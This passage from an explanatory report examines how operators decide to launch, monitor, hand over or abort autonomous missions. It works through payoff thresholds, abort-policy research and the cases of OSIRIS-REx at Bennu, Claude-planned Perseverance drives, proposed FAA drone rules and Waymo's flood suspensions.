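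Approving each run separately makes more sense when the stakes keep changing in ways the software doesn't account for. If a failed delivery would leave a patient without medicine, the penalty for cancelling might be 20 instead of 2. The threshold for launching then falls from 0.76 to (40 − 20)/(10 + 40) = 0.40. A rule that still used the penalty for a doughnut delivery would cancel a run with a 0.6 chance of success, but a dispatcher who knew about the patient should launch it.

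The director who set the risk limits for Autosub3 had this sort of role. It required knowledge of the submarine's value and the science at stake, but not the ability to judge the submarine's software.

People don't automatically set good standards either. Israelsen and colleagues warn that it could take a lot of work to make sure evaluators know enough to set them objectively. For instance, a dispatcher who has just received a report would struggle to notice that the truck's outcome score penalises delay.

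A second objection is that a person should be accountable if the truck injures someone. A company can't discipline a formula, and the victim may reasonably want a person to explain the decision. But the dispatcher is the right person to hold accountable only if they could have decided differently for a good reason. If the report was wrong and the dispatcher had no way of knowing, blaming them protects whoever built the world model, chose the threshold or failed to check past forecasts.

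Misplaced blame also distorts decisions. Suppose a dispatcher expects to be blamed for a capture and dreads this as much as losing another 20 points. Their threshold for launching rises from 0.76 to 58/70 = 0.83, so they cancel runs whose chance of success falls between those values, even though the company would want to launch them. They face no penalty for this caution because nobody finds out which cancelled runs would have succeeded.

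A company can use a rule and still hold people accountable if it names who is responsible for each part. One person might approve the payoffs, another might compare forecasts with results every month, and a dispatcher might have the power to stop any run for a stated reason. The dispatcher would answer for what they knew and did, including failing to report the van, but not for errors in software they couldn't inspect.

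## Reassessing and aborting after the start

A forecast that was right when the truck left can soon be out of date. Suppose the dispatcher launches at a forecast of 0.80, which averages two possibilities. The gang has a two-thirds chance of riding north, which would leave a 0.95 chance of delivery, and a one-third chance of riding towards the route, which would leave 0.50. Once the roadside sensors show which way the gang has gone, the forecast should change to 0.95 or 0.50. A forecast also goes out of date when something happens that the simulations didn't include, such as a road closure.

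Repeating the simulations throughout the mission would keep the forecast current, but it can take too long. In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir used a robot simulator that took an average of 46 seconds to produce a new forecast from ten simulated runs. Their method makes a new forecast only when events differ from what the old one predicted.

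### Event-triggered reassessment

The method works as follows:

1. Before the start, the computer simulates the run several times and sends the supervisor an outcome score. It also stores the simulated positions of the robot at each moment.
2. During the run, it compares the robot's actual position with the stored positions for that moment.
3. It calculates a surprise index for each quantity that the designers chose to monitor, and takes the lowest.
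4. If the lowest index is below a set trigger level, the computer simulates the rest of the run from the current situation, replaces the stored predictions and sends a new score. Otherwise it carries on checking.

The surprise index is the total probability of all results that were less likely under the model than the one observed. It is close to 1 for an expected result and close to 0 for a very surprising one.

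For example, suppose the truck's simulated positions after one minute follow a bell curve, with an average of 400 metres along the route and a standard deviation of 50 metres. If the truck is actually at 420 metres, positions more than 20 metres from the average are less likely, and the index is 0.69. If it is at 300 metres, two standard deviations behind the average, the index is 0.046. This is below a trigger level of 0.05, so the computer would make a new forecast.

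The index would also be 0.046 at 500 metres, although the truck would then be ahead of schedule. A low index means the old forecast is unreliable, and only the new simulations can show whether the truck's prospects have improved or worsened.

Some alarms will be false even with a perfect model, because the index for any one quantity will still fall below 0.05 in 5% of checks. If the computer checks every second, that is three false alarms a minute on average. If each one triggers a new forecast, which takes 46 seconds, the computer will spend nearly all its time forecasting. Wider predictions reduce the number of false alarms but can hide small departures from the plan.

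### Tests in simulation and on a real robot

Conlon and colleagues tested the index with a small wheeled robot, first in simulation and then in a laboratory. The robot crossed rough ground that was in its world model, crossed rough ground that was missing from it, or met an unexpected obstacle. The laboratory tests used sandbags as the rough ground and a cardboard box as the obstacle. Each value is the average index over 20 runs.

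| Condition | Simulated robot | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rough ground included in the model | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Unexpected rough ground | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Unexpected obstacle | 0.08 | 0.26 |

The index clearly separated the three conditions in both settings, though less sharply on the real robot. The figures in the first row suggest that the model predicted more variation than the robot really showed, since the average would have been 0.5 or lower if the two had matched.

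The researchers then compared seven trigger levels from 0 to 1 in simulation. The robot met rough ground after about 20 seconds and a wall after about 40, and the supervisor wanted it to arrive within 60 seconds of driving. With a trigger level of 0, the computer never updated its first, optimistic forecast. With a level of 1, it made new forecasts almost continuously, and the score fell at the rough ground and again, to nearly zero, at the wall. Between these two levels, higher settings gave smaller errors (a correlation of −0.75) but took more computing time (a correlation of 0.86). Checking the index took only 0.003 seconds, so nearly all the computing time went to the new simulations.

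"Error" here means the difference between a forecast and a score the computer recalculated at every step with the same world model. The experiment therefore measured how current the forecasts were, not how well they predicted success. The 60-second limit also excluded the time spent on reassessment. A truck with a gang behind it can't stop for 46 seconds while the computer reassesses, so it would have to keep driving on the old forecast until the new one was ready.

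In a final demonstration, one of the researchers acted as supervisor for ten runs with a trigger level of 0.05. The real robot reported "very bad confidence" when a box blocked it. The supervisor steered it around the box by remote control, after which it reported "very good confidence" and finished the run by itself. This shows that the parts work together, but not that other supervisors would make better decisions with the reports.

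The robot could identify the box from printed tags and add it to the world model before simulating again. Without that information, the computer might detect that the robot was late but still simulate the rest of the route under normal conditions, so the new forecast would again be too optimistic. The index also depends on which quantities are monitored. If the truck's computer monitored only the truck's position, a gang in a van could follow the truck closely without lowering the index.

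### How an abort option changes the launch decision

The option to abort affects the decision to launch because supervisors can abort some runs that would otherwise fail, and so lose less. With a gain of 10 for success, a loss of 40 for failure and a loss of 2 for cancelling, the launch threshold without an abort option is p = 0.76, where p is still the chance that the run would succeed if nobody aborted it.

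Suppose a monitor catches half of all failures early enough for the truck to return safely, at a cost of 5. The average loss from a run that would have failed is then

0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 5 = 22.5.

Launching is better than cancelling when 10p − 22.5(1 − p) > −2, or

p > (22.5 − 2)/(10 + 22.5) = 0.63.

A real monitor will also stop some runs that would have succeeded. If it stops a tenth of them at the same cost, the average gain from a run that would have succeeded falls to

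0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5,

and the threshold becomes (22.5 − 2)/(8.5 + 22.5) = 0.66. A run with a 0.70 chance of success, which the dispatcher would otherwise cancel, is now worth launching. It loses 0.8 on average, compared with 2 for cancelling.

The same monitor lowers the average payoff of very safe runs. It raises the payoff by 17.5 on each run that would have failed and lowers it by 1.5 on each that would have succeeded, so it helps only if p is below 17.5/19, or 0.92. At p = 0.95, the average payoff falls from 7.5 to 6.95. The dispatcher should switch the monitor off for such runs or, better, make it less sensitive.

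Once the truck is moving, the dispatcher needs a lower threshold for continuing than for launching, because aborting loses more than cancelling before the start would have. Let q be the current chance of success if the truck continues. Continuing is worth 10q − 40(1 − q) and a safe retreat is worth −5, so aborting is better when q is below 35/50 = 0.70.

The retreat may itself fail. If the truck has a chance r of getting back safely, aborting is worth −5r − 40(1 − r), and the dispatcher should abort when

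q < 0.7r.

With r = 0.8, for instance, the dispatcher should continue if the chance of success is at least 0.56. This rule applies when the choice is final. If the truck can also abort later, continuing is worth somewhat more.

### Mission-abort policies

Reliability engineers have developed a theory of when to abandon a mission to save the vehicle. *Optimal Mission Abort Policy for Systems Operating in a Random Environment* (Levitin and Finkelstein, 2017) models a system that suffers random shocks, such as a drone in a lightning storm. Each shock raises the system's failure rate. The rule is to abort at the *m*th shock unless finishing the mission would take no longer than retreating.

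In one example, a drone flies 1,250 kilometres in just under six hours, with two emergency landing fields along the way. After 1,062.5 kilometres, or five hours, its destination is closer than any other landing place, so aborting no longer makes sense, regardless of how many times lightning has struck the drone.

A low *m* saves more drones but abandons more missions. An operator can choose the *m* that completes the most missions while keeping the drone's chance of survival above 90%. In mild conditions, the drone can meet that requirement without ever aborting, but in severe conditions even aborting at the first strike isn't enough. An operator who insists on 90% shouldn't launch in those severe conditions.

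We can use the truck's payoffs to work out a simplified rule of this kind. Suppose a drone is on a six-hour flight, a landing field is always one hour away, and each strike adds 0.05 per hour to the failure rate. If no more strikes occur, the drone's chance of surviving another T hours after *m* strikes is e^(−0.05mT).

If the third strike comes after two hours, the drone has a 0.55 chance of surviving the remaining four hours and a 0.86 chance of reaching the landing field. Since 0.55 is less than 0.7 × 0.86 = 0.60, the operator should abort. If the third strike comes after four hours, the chance of finishing is 0.74, and the drone should continue. Solving for the time at which the two choices are equally good gives:

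| Strikes so far | Abort if the latest strike comes within |
|---|---|
| 1 | never abort |
| 2 | the first 1.4 hours |
| 3 | the first 2.6 hours |
| 4 | the first 3.2 hours |

Allowing for further strikes would favour aborting earlier, because continuing usually means more time in the storm.

A retreat can also depend on scarce resources. *Optimal mission abort policy for the heterogeneous two-component system* (Levitin and Finkelstein, 2026) considers two delivery drones that need a technician to guide them down but share one control station. The second drone may have to keep flying until the first has landed or crashed.

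The paper's numerical example applies the same mathematics to two computers under attack by hackers, where either computer can complete the job. If losing a computer's data is at most a tenth as harmful as failing the mission, the best policy is never to abort. If it is 90% as harmful, a computer should abort at the first attack, but only in the first 26% of the mission. The slower the retreat, the shorter this period. The paper also compares the expected loss under the best abort policy with the loss from not starting at all. If starting has the higher expected loss, the operator should not start the mission.

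### Unreliable warnings

Counting shocks works only if the system detects them correctly. *Optimal Abort Policy for Mission-Critical Systems under Imperfect Condition Monitoring* (Sun, Hu and Ye, 2025) studies a drone that inspects power lines and checks its own condition every minute. The check shows a red light 90% of the time if the drone has a defect and 26% of the time if it is healthy. Over the 160 minutes before its return flight, a healthy drone would show about 42 red lights, so an operator who aborted at the first one would hardly ever finish a mission.

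Combining the readings is better. If the chance of a defect is 5% beforehand, one red light raises it to 15%, two in a row to 38% and three in a row to 68%, assuming the errors are independent. Sun and colleagues update this probability every minute and also allow for how long a defective drone is likely to keep flying. In 10,000 simulated missions, they compared their policy with simpler ones, including one that aborts after a set number of red lights within a set period. Failing the mission cost 2,000, and losing the drone cost another 2,000.

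| Time from defect to failure | Policy | Missions completed | Drones lost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One typical duration | Counting red lights | 66.8% | 19.8% | 1,063 |
| One typical duration | Full calculation | 68.1% | 18.8% | 1,013 |
| Either short or long | Counting red lights | 62.1% | 26.8% | 1,293 |
| Either short or long | Full calculation | 68.8% | 24.6% | 1,116 |

The full calculation completed more missions and lost fewer drones. Its advantage was small when defects developed in a typical way and larger when some led to failure quickly and others slowly. The researchers made failures much more common than in real flights so that they could compare the policies. The absolute loss rates are therefore a poor guide to losses among real drones. The full calculation also used the correct probabilities for the simulated drone, which an operator would have to estimate.

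Other recent work addresses unreliable warnings. *Optimal mission aborting under imperfect shock detection* (Luo, Xing and Levitin, 2025) bases the abort decision on the number of detections before a set time, allowing for both missed shocks and false alarms. *Optimizing Mission Abort Policy with Threshold Voting of Imperfect Shock Detectors* (Levitin and Xing, 2026) uses several detectors and registers a shock only when enough of them report it. If three independent detectors were each as accurate as the drone's red light, requiring two of them to agree would raise the detection rate from 90% to 97% and lower the false alarm rate from 26% to 17%. The improvement would be smaller if the detectors shared a flaw.

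The cost of a failure can also change during a mission, and Luo, Xing and Levitin (2026) let it depend on the mission's phase in *Optimal aborting and performance policy in resource constrained missions*. For a delivery drone, a crash over a town would be much worse than one over a field, so the operator might abort while the drone is still over fields, at a level of risk that would be acceptable if the route didn't cross a town.

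### When aborting is impossible or just as dangerous

Sun and colleagues found that a drone in very poor condition should sometimes continue. Suppose it has a 10% chance of finishing (q) and a 12% chance of getting home (r). Under the rule of aborting when q < 0.7r, it should continue, because 0.7 × 0.12 is 0.084, which is less than 0.10. The drone will probably crash either way, and continuing at least gives it a chance of completing the mission. Their policy sometimes keeps such a drone going in the middle of a mission, when the way home is long, and it never aborts late in the mission.

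An abort can also create the danger, as it would have if Autosub3 had tried to surface beneath an ice shelf.

Dispatchers therefore shouldn't lower the launch threshold just because the vehicle has an abort command. If a fifth of the truck's retreats end in capture, the average loss from aborting rises from 5 to 12, and the launch threshold with the imperfect monitor rises from 0.66 to 0.71. If every retreat ended in capture, the threshold would be 0.84, higher than with no monitor, because false alarms would lead to the capture of trucks that would have completed their runs.

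If a mission has a point of no return, supervisors should gather as much evidence as possible before that point, as the Autosub3 team did on the monitored first stretch of each trip. Afterward, a new forecast can't help people prevent a loss, though it may help them prepare for one.

### Pressing on with the plan

Even when people can abort a mission, they may wait too long to do it. Aviation psychologists use the term *plan continuation bias* for the tendency to stick to a plan after conditions have changed, as when a pilot keeps flying towards the planned airport in worsening weather.

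Effort already spent can tempt a supervisor to continue a mission that should be aborted. Suppose the truck has been on the road for an hour and its chance of success has fallen to 0.60. Continuing is worth −10 on average and a safe retreat −5, so the dispatcher should abort. The hour is lost either way and shouldn't affect the decision. But continuing is often justified when the truck has nearly arrived, because little of the danger remains. An observer therefore can't tell good judgement from bias just because a dispatcher continued near the end.

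A gradual decline makes it easier to continue a run for too long. If successive reports give 0.85, 0.78, 0.72 and 0.66, no single drop looks alarming, but the last figure is below 0.70, the threshold at which a safe retreat becomes the better choice. The dispatcher should compare each report with that threshold, not with the previous report. Setting the threshold before launch should help, because nobody has invested anything in finishing the run yet.

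### Handing over control instead of aborting

Aborting gives up the delivery, whereas a person who takes control for a few minutes may be able to save it. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, describe a system that learns when it needs such help. For each action, it chooses one of four levels of autonomy:

- A person performs the action.
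- The system asks for approval before acting.
- The system acts while a person watches and can override it.
- The system acts without supervision.

The system records approvals, refusals and overrides, and uses them to predict how people will respond in similar situations. It then picks the level of autonomy with the lowest expected penalty, counting the time it takes from people. It must get permission before trying a level that its current rules don't allow.

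In one simulation, a campus delivery robot had to learn which doors and road crossings it could handle. On its first trip, it asked people to approve 46% of its actions and performed 42% unsupervised. By trip 150, it performed 87.5% unsupervised, left the rest to a person and no longer asked for approval. It needed about 275 responses from people to learn this for a single route, and about 375 for the whole campus.

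These results depend on the assumption that people respond fairly consistently and eventually settle on a stable view of what the robot can do. Basich and colleagues left experiments with real people to later work. They acknowledge that the method measures the competence of the robot and the person together, so a person who underestimates the robot will keep it at a low level of autonomy. A dispatcher who knows little about the truck could teach it to ask for help in the wrong places.

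The dispatcher can't drive the truck either, so the company would need a remote driver, but the benefit could be large. Suppose the driver can complete any delivery the monitor flags, at a cost of 4, so the company still gains 6. With the same imperfect monitor, the average loss from a run that would have failed falls to 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 6 = 17, and the average gain from one that would have succeeded is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6. The launch threshold is then (17 − 2)/(9.6 + 17) = 0.56, compared with 0.66 when the monitor can only abort. False alarms matter less because the delivery is still completed.

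However, the driver has to be available in time. In a second simulation, a self-driving car had to pass an obstacle by moving into the oncoming lane. It could stop and ask for approval before pulling out, but waiting for an answer was no longer safe once it was in the oncoming lane. Basich and colleagues therefore initially required a person either to drive or to watch and be ready to take over.

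## Launch rules in space, drone and driverless-car operations

In real operations, several people usually share the launch decision, and they settle much of it long before the start. They set conditions in advance, much like an operating envelope, and someone checks on the day that they are met. A vehicle that its operators cannot reach also needs a rule for aborting without them.

### Sampling the asteroid Bennu

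NASA's OSIRIS-REx spacecraft had to touch the asteroid Bennu for a few seconds, blow nitrogen at the surface, catch the loosened dust and rock, and back away. According to *OSIRIS-REx Operational Key Decision Points* (Burns and Lauretta, 2025), Burns, the project manager, was responsible for the spacecraft's safety, and Lauretta, the principal investigator, for the science, budget and schedule. A board of senior team members and partners advised them. Before the spacecraft left Earth, the team identified four decisions that would also need the agreement of the head of NASA's science directorate: where to take the sample, whether to go ahead, when to stow the sample, and whether to release it over Earth.

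Engineers had designed the spacecraft to come down within 25 metres of a chosen point, expecting Bennu to have plenty of safe areas that size, but the asteroid turned out to be strewn with boulders. In *Revisiting OSIRIS-REx Touch-and-Go (TAG) Performance Given the Realities of Asteroid Bennu*, Berry, Getzandanner and colleagues put the largest hazard-free sites at no more than 8 metres in radius. Burns and Lauretta put them at 4 metres. The spacecraft could tip by up to 25 degrees on contact and hit a boulder as it backed away.

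Part of the answer was to replace cautious guesses with measurements. The engineers had allowed for an error of about 1.5% in the size of the first thruster burn, but the error in flight was nearer 0.3%. Many such corrections, together with a navigation system that recognised surface features in camera images, reduced the expected landing error from 17–20 metres to about 8 metres at the Nightingale site. The new figures assumed that no thruster had failed.

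An error of 8 metres was still too large for a site that size, so the engineers gave the spacecraft a way to abort:

1. Before the descent, the team maps the places where contact could be dangerous.
2. On the way down, the software works out the spacecraft's position and speed from its images and predicts where it will touch.
3. It combines the predicted point, and the uncertainty around it, with the hazard map to get a probability of unsafe contact.
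4. If that probability is above a preset threshold at a height of 5 metres, the thrusters fire and the spacecraft retreats.

In their analysis, Berry and colleagues set the threshold so that the total chance of unsafe contact, over all the places where the spacecraft might come down, was 0.5%. The mission's requirement allowed 1%. They then calculated

probability of success = 1 − probability of abort − probability of unsafe contact.

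Burns and Lauretta put the chance of an abort at Nightingale below 8%, which makes the chance of success at least 1 − 0.08 − 0.005 = 0.915. Berry and colleagues point out that the abort option allowed an attempt at a site smaller than the area in which the spacecraft might land. Without it, heading for much of that area would have counted as a danger to the spacecraft rather than a reason to abort and try again.

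"Success" in this formula means only a safe touch, but the mission also needed to collect at least 60 grams of material. This made the choice of site difficult, because an abort was about ten times less likely at the rival site, Osprey, but Nightingale had more fine-grained material. If the chance of an abort at Osprey was 0.8%, the chance of a safe touch there was about 98.7%, compared with 91.5% at Nightingale. Nightingale was then more likely to yield enough material on the first attempt if a safe touch at Osprey was less than 93% as likely to collect enough as one at Nightingale (0.915/0.987 = 0.93).

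The advisory board split over that comparison. The majority trusted the model that predicted how much material each site would yield, and preferred Nightingale. A minority thought that almost any touch would collect enough, whatever the model predicted, and preferred Osprey. Burns and Lauretta chose Nightingale, and NASA's leadership agreed. Better simulations of the descent couldn't have settled the argument, because the two sides disagreed about how much material a touch would collect.

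The consequences of an abort also mattered. According to We Report Space's *OSIRIS-REx To Attempt TAG of Asteroid Bennu* (2020), the thrusters would have disturbed the surface and made the Nightingale maps useless, so a second attempt would have had to use Osprey. Enos (2020), in *OSIRIS-REx Begins its Countdown to TAG*, gives January 2021 as the earliest date for a second attempt. The spacecraft carried enough nitrogen for three attempts. Losing a few months and the better site was far less serious than losing the spacecraft, which helps explain why the team accepted a much higher chance of abort than of unsafe contact.

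### Rehearsals and the final go

The team rehearsed the descent twice in 2020, going as far as the first course correction in April and the second in August. It had planned to make the go decision before the first rehearsal and to set limits on the spacecraft's performance for each step. After the navigation system changed, the team postponed the decision until after the first rehearsal so that it could base those limits on evidence. Outside specialists also reviewed the new system. In the first rehearsal, the software predicted a contact point 2.6 metres from the target. The second rehearsal also stayed within the expected limits.

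These rehearsals were better evidence than most past runs because they used the same spacecraft, software and site as the real attempt, but they could not test the touch.

On the morning of 20 October 2020, controllers in Littleton, Colorado, sent OSIRIS-REx what NASA (2020) calls the final "Go" command. By then the estimated chance of an abort was below 6%, according to We Report Space. The team could follow the updated estimate, but only the software could abort the last part of the descent because radio signals took about 18.5 minutes each way. OSIRIS-REx's *TAG Technical Poster* (2020) places the last check about a minute before contact, and a warning to Earth and a reply would have taken 37 minutes.

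The software let the descent continue. *Autonomous Navigation Performance Using Natural Feature Tracking* (2022) reports that the spacecraft touched down within 1 metre of its target. The touchdown was 3.5 centimetres from the predicted place and 1.4 seconds from the predicted time. Berry and colleagues had allowed for an error of up to 1.27 metres in the predicted place and called the allowance conservative. One touchdown can't show whether the estimated chance of an abort was right.

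The hazard map showed where contact might be dangerous but not how the ground would respond. The sampling head sank up to half a metre into Bennu and threw up what Burns and Lauretta call a "shockingly energetic" shower of particles.

### When a preset rule no longer fits

The team had also decided in advance to lean towards stowing the sample if there was more than a 90% chance that the spacecraft had collected at least 60 grams. The team planned to weigh the sample by spinning the spacecraft with its arm extended, a method with an uncertainty of ±45 grams at three standard deviations, or 15 grams at one. A reading of 80 grams is 1.33 standard deviations above 60, which gives a probability of about 91%, so the team chose 80 grams as the cutoff.

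Two days after OSIRIS-REx touched down on the asteroid Bennu, photographs showed plenty of material in the sampling head, but a rock had wedged the flap open and some material escaped whenever the arm moved. Ground tests had never produced this fault. Spinning the spacecraft to measure the sample's mass would have lost more of it. The result was also unlikely to change the decision about a second attempt, because nobody had a model of how one would go with the flap stuck open. The mission's leaders skipped the measurement and stowed the sample. The capsule brought home 121.6 grams, twice the requirement.

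Fixed criteria worked better for the return to Earth in 2023. NASA's *OSIRIS-REx 'GO' for Sample Capsule Release* lists the questions that each team lead answered a few hours before landing, including whether the capsule would come down in its target area, whether the predicted heat was acceptable and whether the military range was clear. All voted to go. A no-go would have had serious consequences, because the spacecraft would have carried the capsule into an orbit closer to the Sun than its design allowed. Under the expected-value rule, those consequences would justify releasing the capsule even with a fairly low chance of success. However valuable the sample was, though, the capsule still had to be on course for its target area, because a miss could have injured someone.

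Soon after the spacecraft entered orbit, images showed that particles were flying off Bennu, and the team had to decide whether to stay. This was one of the mission's most important decisions, and it was not on the list. Leaving orbit would have badly delayed the mapping. The team used the images to estimate upper limits on the particles' number and energy, judged that a strike was unlikely and would probably do little damage, and stayed.

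### AI-planned drives on Mars

The Perseverance rover drove 210 metres on Mars on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December, along routes planned with Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. NASA describes these as the first drives on another world planned by AI. The engineers at its Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) knew the rover well, but they had to decide whether to send it out with little experience of the planner's competence.

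Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes how engineers used Claude to plan a route for the rover. They gave the model data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude analysed images from orbit, joined ten-metre segments into a route, critiqued its route and suggested revisions. The engineers then ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables, including the rover's projected positions and the hazards along the route.

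The human drivers also reviewed the route and made small changes. At one narrow corridor, ground-level pictures gave them a clearer view of the sand ripples on either side, and they divided the route more finely than the model had. Sand can end a mission. The Spirit rover drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out. NASA says the AI used the same imagery as human planners, but Anthropic says the model had not seen these ground-level pictures.

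A NASA map of the second drive shows that human drivers, not the model, planned the first stretch, using the rover's own images. The map also marks "keep-in zones", the only areas in which the rover's self-driving software could pick its own path between waypoints. The engineers limited in advance how far the rover could stray because a signal to Mars would arrive too late to correct it.

Neither organisation reports an estimated chance of success or a minimum chance required to approve the drives. The evidence for launching came from the checks. Two successes in two attempts don't provide a reliable estimate either, because they are compatible with a success rate as low as 22%.

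Engineers could make those checks because a route is a short list of points that they can compare with a picture of the ground. The delivery truck's policy is harder to inspect because a dispatcher would have to examine its responses to thousands of situations. JPL's engineers expect the AI to halve their planning time, but the sand ripples suggest that they should not spend less time on review.

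### Drones beyond the operator's sight

On 7 August 2025, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed Part 108, a rule for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reports that as of 3 December 2026 the final version had been under White House review since 10 July. The legal deadline for issuing it is 7 December. The final rule may impose different duties from those described here.

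Under the existing rules for small drones, the pilot is responsible for a flight. SkyTrade's *Drone Law Expert Guide* explains that Part 108 would instead make the company operating the drone responsible. Companies doing riskier work would need a certificate and a formal safety management system. Others would need only a permit, which has lighter requirements.

Each company would appoint an operations supervisor. Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained* quotes the FAA as calling this person "the final authority as to the safe and secure operation" of all the company's drones. The supervisor could qualify through training, experience or expertise, and would also be responsible for making sure staff are properly trained, according to Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part 108 NPRM* (2025). DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) adds that companies would have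 to keep detailed records and make sure staff are fit for duty.

A flight coordinator would watch flights as they happen and step in when necessary. AirData notes that one coordinator could oversee several aircraft. According to SkyTrade, a flight would need a coordinator only if the manufacturer's instructions call for one. The manufacturer, who knows the drone best, would in effect decide whether a person has to be ready to intervene. On flights without a coordinator, an abort would presumably depend on the drone's software.

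None of these duties requires estimating the chance that a particular flight will succeed. The operations supervisor has the same authority as the truck's dispatcher, but at a company with hundreds of flights a day, the supervisor could use it only by setting conditions for whole groups of flights.

The number of drones per coordinator should be one of those conditions, and it should depend on the weather. Suppose a coordinator watches ten drones, each of which needs help 2% of the time. If the problems are independent, two or more drones need help at once only 1.6% of the time. If strong wind raises the figure for each drone to 20%, two or more need help at once 62% of the time. A coordinator who easily handles ten drones on a calm day could therefore be overwhelmed by the same number in strong wind.

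Some of the risk also depends on how reliably pilots outside the company will see the drone and give way, which the drone's own forecast can't predict. The proposal would require certain crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position to give way to drones, with exceptions such as near airports. In January 2026 the FAA reopened public comment on this part of the rule, and Ryan cites a later Government Accountability Office report that found gaps in the agency's planning for avoiding collisions.

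### Robotaxis and floodwater

When a driverless taxi company suspends service in a city, it cancels thousands of runs at once. Waymo had to make that decision repeatedly in the spring of 2026.

In San Antonio, a Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road. The Next Web reports that the car detected the water and slowed down but drove in anyway, because its software had no rule that made it stop. The water swept it into a creek. Waymo suspended service in the city in late April and later recalled 3,791 vehicles, since all of them could have the same weakness. The company had no permanent fix yet but sent out an interim update that restricted driving when the risk of flooding was high.

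Flooding in Atlanta exposed a gap in that rule. On Wednesday 20 May, an empty Waymo car drove onto a flooded road during a storm and got stuck, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Suspends Service in Atlanta as Robotaxis Stumped by Floods* (2026). Waymo uses flood alerts from the National Weather Service to guide its plans, but Claims Journal reports that the car reached the water before the agency had issued any. Waymo's trigger had therefore given it no reason to suspend service earlier. The company halted service in Atlanta on Thursday, according to *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service* (Tolomia, 2026).

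Waymo then became much more cautious. Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that service was suspended in five cities, and Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reports six by 25 May. Waymo also stopped all freeway driving, but mainly because of problems around construction zones.

An earlier trigger would keep cars off the road in more floods but also cancel more safe rides. Suppose a city has four flood days a year. Suspending service after an alert might stop the cars on ten days, including three of the flood days. Suspending it whenever a forecast mentions thunderstorms might stop them on 60 days, including all four. The wider rule suspends service on 50 more days to avoid one more flood day, so it is worthwhile only if driving on that day would do more harm than 50 days without service. If the cars reliably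 stopped at water, driving on a flood day would do less harm and the company could keep the narrower rule.

Operators also need a rule for restarting service. Waymo said it would monitor the weather and road conditions to decide when it was safe to resume in Atlanta, while it kept working on the software. The immediate danger passes when the roads dry, but restarting before the software is fixed leaves the cars exposed if the next alert is also late. Service in San Antonio was still suspended in the fourth week of May, about a month after it stopped.

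### How the launch rules compare

| Case | Who approves | Main basis for approval | Who or what can abort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bennu sampling | Project leaders, with NASA's agreement | Simulation, rehearsals and a fixed risk limit | The spacecraft's software |
| Perseverance drives | JPL engineers | Simulation and their own review of the route | Nobody on Earth in time |
| Proposed US drone rules | The company, under its operations supervisor | Manufacturer's instructions and staff qualifications | A flight coordinator, where required |
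| Waymo in flood weather | The company | Weather alerts | The company for a city, the car's software for a road |

Operators rely more on fixed conditions as the number of runs grows. NASA could spend almost two years mapping Bennu and preparing for one touchdown. A driverless-taxi company needs a rule it can apply to a whole city in minutes, and an outside weather alert is easy to follow. But the alert covers a wide area, and a car can run into deep water on a single street.

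Simple counts of past successes played little part in either space case. The Bennu team instead learned from the measured errors of individual burns and navigation updates, much as the Autosub3 team counted faults when it had no losses to count. These errors gave the Bennu team useful evidence before its first landing attempt.

None of the published accounts mentions an outcome score or a planner-quality score. Claude criticized its own route, but this did not produce a forecast that the engineers could compare with a threshold. The closest equivalent is the probability of unsafe contact that OSIRIS-REx calculated during its descent. This was easier to act on than an outcome score because the mission's engineers had set a limit in the same units, but it covered only one kind of danger, at one mapped site, about a minute ahead.

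The San Antonio car also had useful information about its situation, since it had detected the water. Alerting a supervisor might have saved the car if someone could have responded in time, but a rule to brake when it detected water was a simpler remedy.
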